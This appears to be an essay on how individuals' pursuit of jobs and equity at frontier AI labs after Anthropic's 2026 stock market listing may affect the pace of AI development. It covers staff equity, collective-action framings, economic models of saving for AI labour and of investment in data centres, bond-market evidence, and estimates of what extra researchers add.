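# The personal race for AI wealth and jobs, and its effect on frontier development

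## What the personal race is and when it is a collective action problem

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The personal race is the competition among many individuals for jobs, shares or investments in these companies. Each person seeks their own advantage, and none can set the overall pace of AI. This differs from the race between companies, or between countries, to build the strongest system. An engineer who joins Anthropic so that she can buy a house is in the personal race whether or not she cares who builds the best model.

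The size of the prize became public on 19 November 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, listed on the Nasdaq stock exchange. Its staff held about 1.8 billion share options and over 1.1 billion units of other share-based pay (Cameron, 2026, *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic's record IPO*). *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say* (Compton, 2026) put the total at $232 billion for roughly 5,300 people, an average of about $44 million each.

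### Reasons to hurry

The most obvious reason is pay. In 2025 Meta offered a few researchers more than $100 million for their first year, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025). Such offers are very rare, but pay has also risen for a larger group. A 2026 working paper from the US National Bureau of Economic Research tracked about 42,000 American AI researchers. The Chinese outlet 爱范儿, citing the paper in *AI加速了科学，也在掏空大学* (2026), reported that pay for the top 1 per cent rose from $595,000 to $1.94 million a year in companies and from $301,000 to $392,000 in universities. According to the study team's own summary, which appeared in bb.lv's *Специалисты по ИИ получают пару миллионов USD в год* (2026), 68 per cent of US AI researchers worked in business by 2019, up from 48 per cent in 2001. The study's career data end in 2021, before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the current boom.

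Shares have done far better than salaries. The Brazilian magazine Exame (2026) estimated that $100,000 of shares received by an Anthropic employee in 2023 was worth about $23 million on paper by August 2026, before accounting for dilution and limits on selling.

High pay and rising share prices draw people into any boom, but this one also comes with a belief that the chance to get rich will soon close for good. The expected cause is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. An essay republished by CuencaHighLife sets out the popular version, in which people have a limited time to build wealth before AI and robots can replace human labour entirely, and after that everyone stays in the class they already occupy. The essay's version has the rich owning superintelligent machines that work for them, while everyone else forms a "permanent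 underclass". A Wall Street Journal column by Tim Higgins, reprinted by To Vima, quotes Sheridan Clayborne, a young man in the start-up scene, as saying, "This is the last chance to build generational wealth." Higgins also traced a similar warning that spread on social media and was falsely attributed to Jensen Huang, the head of the chip maker Nvidia.

There is an economic argument behind the slang. Most people live by selling their work. If machines can do that work for less, wages may fall while the income from owning the machines rises. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* gives a guess of about 1 in 3 that human wages crash below subsistence within 20 years, and 2 in 3 within 100, though it adds that people could still live well on dividends, welfare or charity. In the most extreme of Anthropic's published scenarios, as Truthdig's *Do Androids Dream of Electric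 Layoffs?* reports, labour's share of national income drops from 60 to 45 per cent by 2030 and the share going to owners of capital rises by the same amount. TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?* argues that people who own and control a piece of AI could keep real power even after AI outperforms them at work. Economists who study transformative AI (AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did) have modelled households that save to own a share of AI labour.

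Many people think the belief is wrong. Anish Acharya, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, called the permanent underclass an absurd and gloomy fantasy, according to the Chinese outlet IT之家 in *硅谷知名风投A16z合伙人* (2026). He counts about 20 influential companies at each layer of the AI industry, where pessimists see two winners, and points out that hiring in radiology is still strong. But a start-up investor has his own reasons to think opportunity is widely spread, and radiology jobs in 2026 are weak evidence about a world with AGI. The LessWrong essay *Against the permanent underclass* makes an objection that is harder to answer. It accepts that returns on capital will spike and that an unhappy underclass may well appear for a time, but argues that it might not be permanent. Someone would have to keep protecting property rights, holding the monopoly on violence and running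 the computer clusters, and it is unclear how the owners of capital would ensure that. If they couldn't, owning shares would protect nobody. Still, the belief can motivate people even if it is wrong, and some people clearly hold it.

AI researchers have their own, narrower version. Axios' *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem* (3 August 2026) reported that some researchers see "a narrowing window in which their expertise commands a premium". They fear that their bargaining power will shrink as AI systems take over more of the work of building new models. Exame relayed Axios' claim the same day without adding evidence. Axios didn't name these researchers or say how many there were, so its report is evidence that some researchers think this, but very little evidence of how common the view is. The closest it has to a named source is Tara Shulman, a financial adviser to newly rich technology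 workers, who said that engineers with a lot of equity ask her "very often" what happens if their lucrative careers change.

This narrower worry requires only that AI get good at AI research, not that AGI end all paid work. The people who hold the worry are the ones making that happen. Besides money, the same Axios report lists their motives as access to computing power, influence over what a lab builds, status and ideology.

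People in the personal race need not favour rule by AI or expect an AI to reward them. Qureshi, introducing an interview with the journalist Jasmine Sun, lists the wish to secure one's own future among the common motives of AI builders, and separately mentions a few people who hope that machines will run the world. Someone in the personal race may dread that outcome, because she wants to be rich in a human economy where human courts uphold her claim to her shares.

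### How staff equity works

Equity is a claim on a company's value, in the form of shares or options to buy shares. Start-ups are usually short of cash, so they pay staff partly in equity. An option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a fixed "exercise" price, even if the market price rises. International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Makes Most of Its Workers Millionaires* reports an average exercise price of 52 cents for options Anthropic granted up to the end of 2023, and a listing price of $83. At those prices, each option was worth $82.48 before tax, and an employee with 100,000 of them had gained about $8.2 million.

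This is why when someone joins can matter more than what job they do. A junior employee who joined in 2023 could easily end up richer than a senior one who joined in early 2026, because the senior employee's equity was granted at a much higher share price. So hurrying to join makes some sense even for someone who has never heard of the permanent underclass.

Staff come to own their equity over several years, under a schedule called vesting, and those who leave early usually lose the part that hasn't vested. At the end of September 2026, Anthropic's option holders had paper gains of $119 billion, of which about $73 billion had vested. The remaining $46 billion or so was in effect a payment for staying. Andrew Benson, who runs Hill, a marketplace for private-company shares, told CNN that the company's rise had certainly kept people from leaving, because they knew what leaving would cost them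 (TRT Haber, *Anthropic çalışanlarının neredeyse tamamı artık milyoner*, 2026).

Even vested shares are hard to sell while a company is private, because there is no open market for them. Some companies arrange a tender offer, an organised sale in which staff may sell some of their shares to investors. Bloomberg reported in *Anthropic Plans Employee Tender Offer at $350 Billion Valuation* (2026) that Anthropic was preparing one in February 2026 at a valuation of at least $350 billion. Nine months later the listing valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, so anyone who sold in the spring missed a large further gain on those shares.

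The other way for staff to turn their shares into cash is a stock market listing, or initial public offering (IPO). The company files a registration statement with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, sets a price after the regulator's review, and sells shares to the public. Anthropic submitted its first draft registration statement confidentially and said this gave it "the option to go public". Staff normally can't sell for the first three to six months, a period called the lock-up. Anthropic's terms were looser. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10 per cent of their holdings on the first day of trading, and up to another 35 per cent after the company's results for fiscal 2026.

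The filing doesn't disclose how rich individual employees became, so outsiders can only estimate it. Hill's model puts about 5,100 of them above $1 million and about 600 above $100 million. Another research firm, Sacra, estimated that about 2,800 current and former staff had at least $1 million, but it counted only vested equity and assumed a lower company value than at the close of the first day's trading.

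Who receives the money also matters. Investors' cash goes to staff when staff sell their own shares, and to the company when it issues new ones. Anthropic sold 956 million shares in the offering and its founders sold another 23 million, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026), so nearly all of the $81 billion went to the company.

### Four claims

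People who worry about the personal race make four claims, each of which needs its own evidence. They claim that personal gain draws people and money into AI, that this influx speeds up AI development, that it weakens restraint (any delay, limit or stop that a lab puts on a model for safety), and that the participants or the public would be better off with less of this race.

The easiest of these claims to believe is that personal gain draws people in. Some candidates pay thousands of dollars for coaching before interviews at the top AI companies, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in Axios' *AI+* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has worried that new staff are coming for the money, a source told Axios.

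Whether the personal race speeds up frontier development is harder to establish. Many of the moves that make the news are transfers between labs, which leave the total number of AI researchers unchanged. For example, Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer architecture, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI in June 2026 (Axios, *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest*, 2026). How much one more researcher adds to progress is an empirical question. Money affects speed more directly. Anthropic has about $900 billion of commitments for data centres and compute (the computing power that trains and runs AI models), and the proceeds of its stock market listing will help pay for them (Hindustan Times, *Anthropic's Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*).

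Restraint could weaken even if AI progress did not speed up. One applicant told Axios that an Anthropic interviewer had asked how they would feel if the company abandoned its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the stock went to zero. The question makes sense only if a person's shares might influence their answer about safety. Frazier (2026) also warns in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs* that as professors and students leave universities for the labs, society may lose the expertise it needs to govern what the labs build.

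The claim that people would be better off with less racing is the hardest to establish, partly because faster AI could also bring large benefits sooner, and partly because the answer can differ between the staff and everyone else.

### Who gets hurt

In a collective action problem, each person acts sensibly, but they all like the result less than one they could have reached together. In the best-known case, the prisoner's dilemma, each person gains by taking part in an activity regardless of what the others do, yet all would be better off if nobody took part. In an assurance problem, each person would hold back if sure that enough others would too, but lacks that assurance. An externality is a cost that falls on people outside the activity, so the participants may come out ahead even when all of them take part.

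The following example, with invented numbers, shows how the three differ. Suppose that 10,000 people can join AI labs, and that each one who joins gains $5 million and adds one in a million to the chance that AI kills everyone. One worker would accept a one-in-a-million risk of death for $10, which values her life at $10 million. Joining costs her $10 in added risk and brings her $5 million. With eight billion people alive, her decision causes 8,000 deaths in expectation.

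If all 10,000 join, the added risk is about 1 per cent. Each worker values her own exposure to that risk at $100,000, so she is still $4.9 million ahead and has no reason to regret the outcome or sign an agreement to prevent it. The harm falls on everyone else, for whom a 1 per cent risk means 80 million expected deaths. This is a grotesque externality. Each worker's $5 million would outweigh the 8,000 expected deaths she adds only if each life counted for less than $625.

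The staff themselves are in a prisoner's dilemma only if the danger they create together outweighs what each one gains. One per cent of the value a worker puts on survival must exceed $5 million, so she must value survival at more than $500 million. The table shows the results for one worker, first if she values survival at $10 million and then if she values it at $1 billion. The last row keeps the $10 million but assumes she also values taking part in a successful joint refusal at $6 million.

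| What she values | Others stay out, she joins | Others stay out, so does she | Others all join, so does she | Others all join, she stays out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survival at $10 million (externality) | +$4,999,990 | 0 | +$4,900,000 | −$99,990 |
| Survival at $1 billion (prisoner's dilemma) | +$4,999,000 | 0 | −$5,000,000 | −$9,999,000 |
| Survival at $10 million, a joint refusal at $6 million (assurance problem) | +$4,999,990 | +$6,000,000 | +$4,900,000 | −$99,990 |

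In the middle row, she does better by joining regardless of what the others do, but if they all reason this way, each ends up $5 million worse off than if nobody had joined. The $500 million figure is very high for her own life alone, but a person who also counts her children, her friends and the human future as part of what she stands to lose might well refuse to take a 1 per cent chance of losing all of it in exchange for $5 million. The more the staff care about other people, the closer they come to a real dilemma among themselves.

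A second way a dilemma could arise is if the $5 million lost its value once all the staff had it. San Francisco housing is a mild example. TRT Haber, citing the property firm Redfin, reported that the typical home there sold for about $1.7 million in October 2026, some 19 per cent more than a year before. If employees wanted the money only to outbid colleagues for the same houses, they would gain nothing by all getting rich, but the risk would remain, and anyone who stayed out would be priced out of the city. In the example, though, the money would have to lose at least 98 per cent of its value before the staff were worse off for all having joined, which seems unlikely. Fear of the permanent underclass doesn't obviously create a dilemma either, because 10,000 rich employees would still be far richer than eight billion other people.

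In the bottom row, by contrast, the worker joins if the others join, but if she is sure they will stay out, she stays out too and is happier for it. Both outcomes can last, and which one happens depends on what each worker expects the others to do.

Real cases will be harder to classify than those in the table. Nobody knows how much risk each worker adds, and the amount will vary. A good safety researcher may reduce the risk. If a worker turns a job down, someone else may take it, and then her refusal changes the risk only by the difference between what the two of them would add. The distinction still matters, because a remedy for one structure can fail in another. A credible public count of who would stop if others stopped might be enough to solve an assurance problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, people would sign up and then cheat, so an agreement needs enforcement. If the harm is an externality,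 the staff have no selfish reason to agree to anything, so the pressure has to come from outside, through law, liability or taxes.

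## A model of households saving for a share of AI labour

People who believe AI will soon lock in who is rich can act on that belief by saving more of their income, even if they can't get a job at an AI lab. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models an economy in which every household does this at once. Households save enormous amounts and interest rates rise to several times their normal level, but no household ends up with a larger share of AI labour than it would have had otherwise.

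### Who gets the AI labour

Maresca, an economist at New York University, starts from the standard growth model for studying saving. Firms combine capital, such as machines and buildings, with labour to produce output. Households earn wages and income from their capital. Each year they decide how much to consume and how much to save, either by buying capital or by lending to one another through bonds. Each additional machine adds less output than the one before, so the return on capital falls as everyone saves more.

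Maresca adds transformative AI to this economy. When it arrives, productivity growth jumps from 1.8 to 30 per cent a year, and AI takes over all the work that people did. The total amount of labour doesn't change, so an economy with 100 million workers becomes one with AI that does the work of 100 million people. The wages for that work, which make up 64 per cent of output in his version of the model, go to whoever controls the AI.

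The households don't know when transformative AI will arrive. Maresca treats it as the product of an unknown number of breakthroughs, each with some chance of coming in a given month. From this he derives the probability that it arrives in each of the next 60 years, and the probability that it never does. He fits these probabilities to two sets of forecasts, one from Ajeya Cotra, who studied AI timelines at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and one from Metaculus, a site that pools many forecasters' predictions. The Metaculus forecasts give a higher probability of arrival in the next few years.

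What a household gets depends on how rich it is, compared with everyone else, on the day transformative AI arrives. The exact rule is:

AI labour of household i = (kᵢ / K)^λ ÷ the average of (kⱼ / K)^λ over all households j

Here kᵢ is the household's capital, K is the average household's capital, and λ (lambda) sets how strongly a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. At λ = 0 everyone gets the same amount, as though the government had given each worker a machine to do her old job while she keeps the wage. At λ = 1 a household that is 10 per cent richer gets 10 per cent more AI labour, and above 1 it gets more than 10 per cent more. Maresca doesn't specify whether markets or politics divide the AI labour. He thinks λ could be well above 1, because control of AI may concentrate among the wealthiest.

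If there are only two households, with $100,000 each, each would get half of the AI labour. At λ = 1, if one of them doubles its wealth, it owns $200,000 of the $300,000 total, and its share rises from 50 to 67 per cent. The other household's share falls to 33 per cent, though its wealth hasn't changed. A household that doubled its wealth alone would get 80 per cent at λ = 2 and 94 per cent at λ = 4. If both double their wealth, each still gets 50 per cent at any value of λ.

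### Why interest rates part from the return on capital

In the ordinary growth model, a household earns the same return whether it buys a machine or lends the money to someone else who buys one. If lending paid less, nobody would lend. In Maresca's version, a machine also brings its owner a larger claim on AI labour, so a household that lends instead wants extra interest to make up for the claim it gives up. Suppose a machine earns 2 per cent a year and the claim is worth another 8 per cent. Then nobody will lend at less than 10 per cent, and borrowers will pay 10 per cent because the machine and the claim together are worth that much to them.

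Maresca calls the additional part the strategic premium. He calculates it by multiplying the probability that transformative AI arrives next year by λ/k, the additional AI labour that one more unit of capital would bring, and by the present value of the wages that labour will earn from then on. The present value counts each future dollar for less the richer the household will be when it gets it. The premium is zero if λ is zero. It is also zero once transformative AI has arrived, because nobody can change their share after that.

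These are the interest rates in the first year after households form their beliefs:

| λ | One-year rate, Cotra | One-year rate, Metaculus | 30-year rate, Cotra | 30-year rate, Metaculus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no contest) | 3.05% | 3.07% | 7.21% | 5.66% |
| 1 | 9.85% | 16.34% | 12.22% | 12.47% |
| 2 | 10.50% | 17.70% | 12.88% | 14.11% |
| 4 | 10.87% | 18.51% | 13.29% | 15.44% |

Nearly all of the effect appears once a household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth. With the Metaculus forecasts, raising λ from 0 to 1 adds about 13 percentage points to the one-year rate, while raising it from 2 to 4 adds less than one. So Maresca's result doesn't depend much on his guess that the very richest will get a disproportionate share.

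Saving changes even more. Without the contest, households that expect to be much richer soon have little reason to save, so they spend more than the economy produces for the first 5 to 12 years and run down their capital. At λ = 1, they start by saving about 80 per cent of output. This builds up so much capital that each machine earns less, but interest rates stay high because the claim on AI labour is still valuable.

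Maresca concedes that these saving rates are extreme. A household that actually saved four-fifths of its income would have trouble paying the rent.

### Why he calls it a prisoner's dilemma

Suppose that the AI labour in the two-household example is worth $1 million in total, and that a household must give up $100,000 of consumption to double its wealth, after counting everything the additional capital earns. If neither household doubles its wealth, each gets $500,000. If only one does, it gets $567,000 after subtracting the lost consumption, and the other gets $333,000. If both do, each gets $400,000. Each household is better off doubling its wealth whatever the other does, but if both do, each ends up $100,000 worse off than if neither had. Both households have the same incentive, and both lose by following it, at any cost below about $167,000, which is the value of the AI labour a household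 gains by doubling its wealth.

Maresca argues that in the full model, all households would be better off if they could agree to save only as much as their expectations of growth justify. This follows fairly directly from his assumptions. Identical households always end up with identical shares, so the best they can do together is to save as if their shares were guaranteed. If they save more than that, they give up more in consumption now than the additional capital gives back later.

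This is a dilemma among the participants, which the lab employees with their $5 million each mostly didn't face. It arises in Maresca's model because all the households compete for a fixed total. The result is quite different if only a few compete. If one of 100 equal households doubles its wealth at λ = 1, its share rises from 1 per cent to 1.98 per cent, and each of the other 99 loses about 1 per cent of what it would have had. The saver has no reason to want a truce, because it nearly doubled its share at the expense of households that weren't competing. That is an externality, and it is probably closer to the situation in 2026, when far more people go about their lives as usual than try to get rich before AGI.

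Maresca assumes away such differences by giving all his households the same wealth and the same beliefs. He says the average household probably doesn't share the views of people who forecast AI for a hobby or a living. His model also has no limits on borrowing, and it assumes AI replaces all human labour overnight. He expects that a version with differing beliefs, borrowing limits or gradual automation would produce more plausible saving, and that the contest would still raise saving and interest rates. He may be right, but he didn't solve any of those versions.

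The prisoner's dilemma depends most on the assumption that the total amount of AI labour is fixed. In reality, people who want more AI labour can pay for more chips and data centres. Maresca mentions that households could instead invest in AI labour as they do in machines, but leaves this to future research because it would complicate the model a lot. If saving creates new AI workers, a household can gain without anyone else losing, and much of the dilemma could disappear.

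### The contest doesn't bring AI sooner

Maresca's model does not support the claim that the personal race speeds up AI. It takes the arrival probabilities for transformative AI as given, so they stay the same however much households save or spend. Maresca acknowledges that the real pace probably depends on private research spending and on policy, and that both may respond to what people expect.

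The model also has only one kind of capital. A share in a supermarket chain gives its owner as much AI labour as a share in Anthropic, so households competing for AI labour have no particular reason to fund an AI company, let alone work for one.

If the saving did fund AI research, part of the consumption households gave up would make 30 per cent growth start earlier, and they might think that worthwhile. But if AI developed in a hurry is more likely to kill them, their saving would also increase that risk. Maresca's model includes no chance of catastrophe, so it can't be used to weigh the earlier growth against the risk.

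### From share prices to data centres

The wish for wealth can speed up AI only if investors' enthusiasm turns into equipment. In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, the MIT economist Caballero (2026) models one way this can happen. The paper has several versions, including one dated 11 June 2026 and a July revision that the National Bureau of Economic Research circulates as working paper 34722. The argument is the same in both.

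Suppose a data centre costs $1 billion to build and the stock market would value it at $1.5 billion. A company can then sell shares in a new data centre for more than it costs, so it builds one. Economists call the ratio of market value to building cost Tobin's q, and here it is 1.5. Caballero assumes that capital grows at the rate ψ log q − δ, where δ is the rate at which equipment wears out and ψ is how strongly companies respond to prices. The capital stock grows faster when q is higher, and it shrinks if q is so low that companies don't replace all the equipment that wears out.

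In Caballero's model, q rises when investors believe that AI capital will pay a bonus on top of its ordinary return. Investors who expect a bonus of 3 per cent will accept a lower ordinary return, so the company gets more money for each share it sells. Funding is cheaper only in this sense, because the general interest rate rises during the boom as everyone tries to invest at the same time. If the boom succeeds, the rate later falls, because AI shifts income from workers to owners of capital, who in the model save more as they get richer.

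The economy in this model can settle in one of two states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. If it starts with little and investors price everything correctly, it stays there, even though the high-capital state would sustain itself once reached. It moves to the high-capital state only if investors are too optimistic for a time.

In the main case the optimism is wrong, because the bonus doesn't exist. Investors gradually learn this from disappointing returns, and after t years the bonus they expect has shrunk to 1/(1 + ht) of its original size, where h is how fast they learn. If h is 0.25 a year, half of the expected bonus is gone after 4 years and three-quarters after 12. The effect on the economy depends on how much capital companies have built by then. If they have built enough, share prices fall but the data centres stay, and the economy continues towards the high-capital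 state, where wages are higher. If investors lose confidence too early, share prices drop suddenly and the capital stock shrinks back to where it started. In the June version, Caballero compares this to the dot-com boom, when share prices collapsed but the internet still turned out to be important.

Investors bear the losses either way. They buy at prices that later fall, and they cut their consumption to finance construction. Wages never fall below their starting level, even after a crash, though workers' share of total income shrinks if the boom succeeds. But the workers in this model own no assets and never lose their jobs. A lab employee paid mostly in equity is in the position of both an investor and a worker.

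High share prices could plausibly lead to more AI capacity, and people who bid up AI shares in the hope of getting rich contribute to this. They contribute even if they buy old shares from an employee, because a higher price helps the company when it next sells new ones. Caballero doesn't estimate the size of the effect, and his numerical examples are only illustrative. His model covers building capacity to run AI, but not research on better systems. As in Maresca's model, AI harms people only through prices, so the model has no bearing on restraint.

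### What bond markets show

If most households were saving for a share of AI labour, real interest rates (rates after inflation) ought to be very high. Rates are a well-known test of whether investors expect transformative AI. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) argued that expecting either a boom or a catastrophe would raise them, because people who expect to be rich or dead in ten years want to spend now, by borrowing or saving less. Without the contest for AI labour, Maresca's model is the same argument applied only to a boom.

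The US government sells inflation-protected bonds, whose yields are real interest rates. *US-Anleihen* (2026), on the German site aktiencheck.de, reported real yields on 23 November 2026 of 2.78 per cent for ten years and 3.19 per cent for 30. The only figure for very short loans is a rough one of about 0.3 per cent, which a separate article of 19 November, also headed *US-Anleihen* (2026), got by subtracting inflation of 3.7 per cent from the Federal Reserve's policy rate of 4 per cent.

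| Real interest rate | Maresca's model, nobody expects transformative AI | Growth expected, no contest | Contest at λ = 1 | United States, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-term | 2.8% | about 3.1% | 9.9–16.3% | about 0.3% |
| 30-year | 2.8% | 5.7–7.2% | 12.2–12.5% | 3.19% |

The 2.8 per cent comes from putting Maresca's parameters into his formula for a steady economy. The actual 30-year yield is much closer to that than to any figure in the other columns. The short-term rate is below all of these figures, but the Federal Reserve largely controls it, so it is weak evidence of what households expect.

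Real yields have been climbing, though. The ten-year yield rose by about one percentage point in a year, and an auction of ten-year inflation-protected bonds on 19 November produced a yield of 2.903 per cent, the highest since July 2002 (*US-Inflationsanleihen*, 2026). There are explanations other than AI. In July, when the 30-year real yield reached its highest level since 2010, *30-Year Treasury Yield still 5.06%, 30-Year TIPS Yield Highest since 2010 Reintroduction* (Richter, 2026) attributed the rise to fear of inflation and the amount of new government debt. The aktiencheck.de article of 17 November, *US-Anleihen* (2026), attributed that month's rise to investors expecting the Federal Reserve to tighten further. Belief in AI may also have contributed, but its effect is hard to separate from the others.

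In Maresca's model, households save less if they only expect a boom but far more if they are competing for a share of AI labour, so saving is a better test of whether the contest has begun. Americans saved 4.1 per cent of their after-tax income in October 2026, according to official figures cited in Global Times' *US core PCE inflation hits 3-year high in October* (2026). ActionForex's *US* (2026) gives 3.7 per cent for October 2025 and 4.9 per cent for November 2024. These rates aren't comparable with Maresca's 80 per cent, because he measures saving as the share of total output that isn't consumed. But the US saving rate should have risen sharply if the contest had begun in earnest, and it has not done so.

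One explanation is that most people don't expect transformative AI any time soon. In an essay version of their argument, Chow and colleagues pointed out that low long-term rates mean that either transformative AI is far off or the markets are badly wrong about it. On the podcast Macro Musings in April 2026, Halperin was still discussing why interest rates didn't yet reflect Silicon Valley's growth expectations.

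The other explanation is that the models are wrong about how people who expect transformative AI would behave. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so growth from AI may not lead to higher rates. Households may also expect governments to share out the gains, which would put λ near zero and remove the reason to race.

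Even direct evidence of how bond markets react to AI can be interpreted in opposite ways, depending on the model. *Pricing Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examined US government bond yields around 15 release events for major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Yields fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. In the paper's model, this means that the typical release led investors to expect slower growth, or to think that both extinction and limitless abundance were less likely. Bond prices can't be used to separate those two outcomes, because money is useless after either. Caballero cites the same result as consistent with his own theory, in which news of faster AI progress points to a future with more capital and lower interest rates.

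Bond prices are a poor measure of the personal race. Richter puts the US government's marketable debt at $31.8 trillion, and its price depends on pension funds, banks and central banks as well as on people who worry about the permanent underclass. Someone who thinks she has five years to get rich probably won't buy a government bond and is more likely to buy AI shares or apply to a lab. If there are only a few thousand people like her, they could transform hiring at Anthropic without moving the 30-year yield.

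## What extra researchers and money add, and Meta's hiring campaign as a test

Maresca's model fixes AI's arrival date in advance, and Caballero's covers data centres but not research, so neither helps with the question of whether one more person at a lab brings AGI closer. For that, economists use a production function, a formula that turns the inputs to research into a speed of progress. The simplest one for AI is:

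rate of progress = A × C^α × L^β

Here C is the compute available for research, L is the number of researchers, and A covers everything else, such as how hard the remaining ideas are to find. The exponents α and β set how strongly progress responds to compute and researchers, so adding one per cent more researchers speeds up progress by about β per cent. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (2025) uses this form, known as Cobb-Douglas, with computers as capital and everyone in an AI-related occupation as labour.

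If β is 0.4, doubling the number of researchers makes progress only 1.32 times as fast (2^0.4 ≈ 1.32). One reason is that twice as many people share the same computers, so each can run half as many experiments. They also duplicate one another's work. Trammell (2026) points out in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that copying a factory doubles its output, but copying a research team may just lead to the same algorithm being discovered twice. Some work also has to happen in order. In Trammell's example, no number of engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over.

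### How much time one researcher saves

Suppose 10,000 researchers are working towards AGI and need another five years. These numbers are invented. If compute and everything else stay the same, L researchers would need 5 × (10,000 / L)^0.4 years.

One more researcher then saves about 1 hour and 45 minutes. Adding 10,000 researchers cuts the five years to about 3.8, which saves a little over an hour per added researcher. The average is lower because the added researchers crowd one another.

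Getting AGI 1 hour and 45 minutes sooner adds up, across eight billion people, to about 1.6 million years of human life lived after AGI instead of before it. The formula doesn't account for whether those years are better or worse, or whether the hurry makes a disaster more likely.

The 0.4 is a guess based on how labs divide their research budgets. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) show in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that if a lab spends optimally, the share of its research budget that goes to an input equals that input's exponent. If a dollar of salary bought more progress than a dollar of compute, the lab would move money from chips to people until the two bought the same amount. The Information reported that OpenAI spent around $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, which makes salaries about 41 per cent of the total. Cunningham and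 colleagues cite an estimate that about a third of the cost of training models went to researchers' pay. With β at one third, one more researcher saves about an hour and a half, and doubling the staff cuts the time to 4.0 years.

But labs that double or triple their staff every year may not have the mix of researchers and other resources they want. If a lab can't find enough good researchers, it spends less on them than it would like, and their share of the budget understates the value of adding one more. If the true β were 0.6, one more researcher would save over two and a half hours, and doubling the staff would cut the remaining time to 3.3 years.

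### Whether researchers can stand in for compute

The Cobb-Douglas form makes an implicit assumption about how well people can replace computers. A lab with many researchers and few chips might design better experiments and so need fewer of them, or it might have more good ideas than it can test.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how easily AI labs can substitute compute for staff. They collected data on staff, pay, compute and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese lab DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over that period, so a strong shift towards compute would mean that the two are easy to swap. Their measure is the elasticity of substitution, σ. When pay rises by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a lab that minimises the cost of its research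 uses about σ per cent more compute per employee. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1.

Whitfill and Wu's baseline estimate is 2.58, which means researchers can replace compute fairly easily. But an experiment near the frontier takes more compute as the best models get bigger. When they counted how many frontier-sized experiments a lab could run, instead of its raw compute, the estimate fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in their model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean researchers can't replace frontier experiments at all.

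Both numbers come from 27 yearly observations of four companies, and the data are rough. The headcounts include operations and product staff. For research compute, Whitfill and Wu took a report that OpenAI's was one third of its training compute in 2024 and applied that ratio to every lab in every year. An Epoch AI estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite is almost the reverse, with 90 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 going to experiments and 10 per cent to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio does not distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody outside the labs knows whether it did. Whitfill and Wu say their baseline result holds qualitatively in all their checks, but it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, below the threshold of 1, when they calculated compute prices differently.

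A year later, Whitfill and Wu co-wrote the paper with Cunningham, in which they call these findings inconclusive. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes Epoch AI as saying that it knows of no good estimate for AI and offering the US manufacturing figure, 0.7, as a rough guide.

The table shows the same calculation for each value, with compute held fixed and people initially accounting for 40 per cent of the research effort.

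| How well researchers replace compute | One more researcher saves | Time left with twice the staff | Time left with ten times the staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| σ = 2.58 (Whitfill and Wu, baseline) | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3.7 years | 1.3 years |
| σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3.8 years | 2.0 years |
| σ = 0.7 (US manufacturing) | 1 hour 45 minutes | 3.9 years | 2.5 years |
| σ = 0 (Whitfill and Wu, frontier experiments) | nothing | 5 years | 5 years |

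Except in the bottom row, the answer for one person or even for a doubling hardly depends on σ. The disagreement over σ matters far more for predicting what happens when AI systems supply the equivalent of millions of researchers. For someone deciding whether to take a job, the share of the work that people do matters more than σ, unless σ is close to zero, in which case she adds nothing until somebody buys more chips.

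Hiring also appears to be a weak substitute for compute. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) studies growth in the length of the tasks that AI can complete. In its main model, halving the growth of compute also halves the growth in task length. If labs keep hiring at the old rate, growth in task length still falls by about 45 per cent, according to a back-of-the-envelope calculation that assumes the Cobb-Douglas form.

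All these estimates come from years when compute was growing very fast, so it is hard to tell how much of the progress came from better ideas. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) argues that the growth in compute makes research effort look more productive than it is. Most of the estimates also predate AI that does much of the coding. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that the lines of code its average engineer merges per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. An extra researcher might now add more, because she directs many AI agents, or less, because the agents already do the work she would have done. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an inexpensive way to find out: ask research managers how much faster they would go with twice the researchers, with twice the compute, and with both. It would be useful if a lab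 did this and published the answers.

### Three ways people and money arrive

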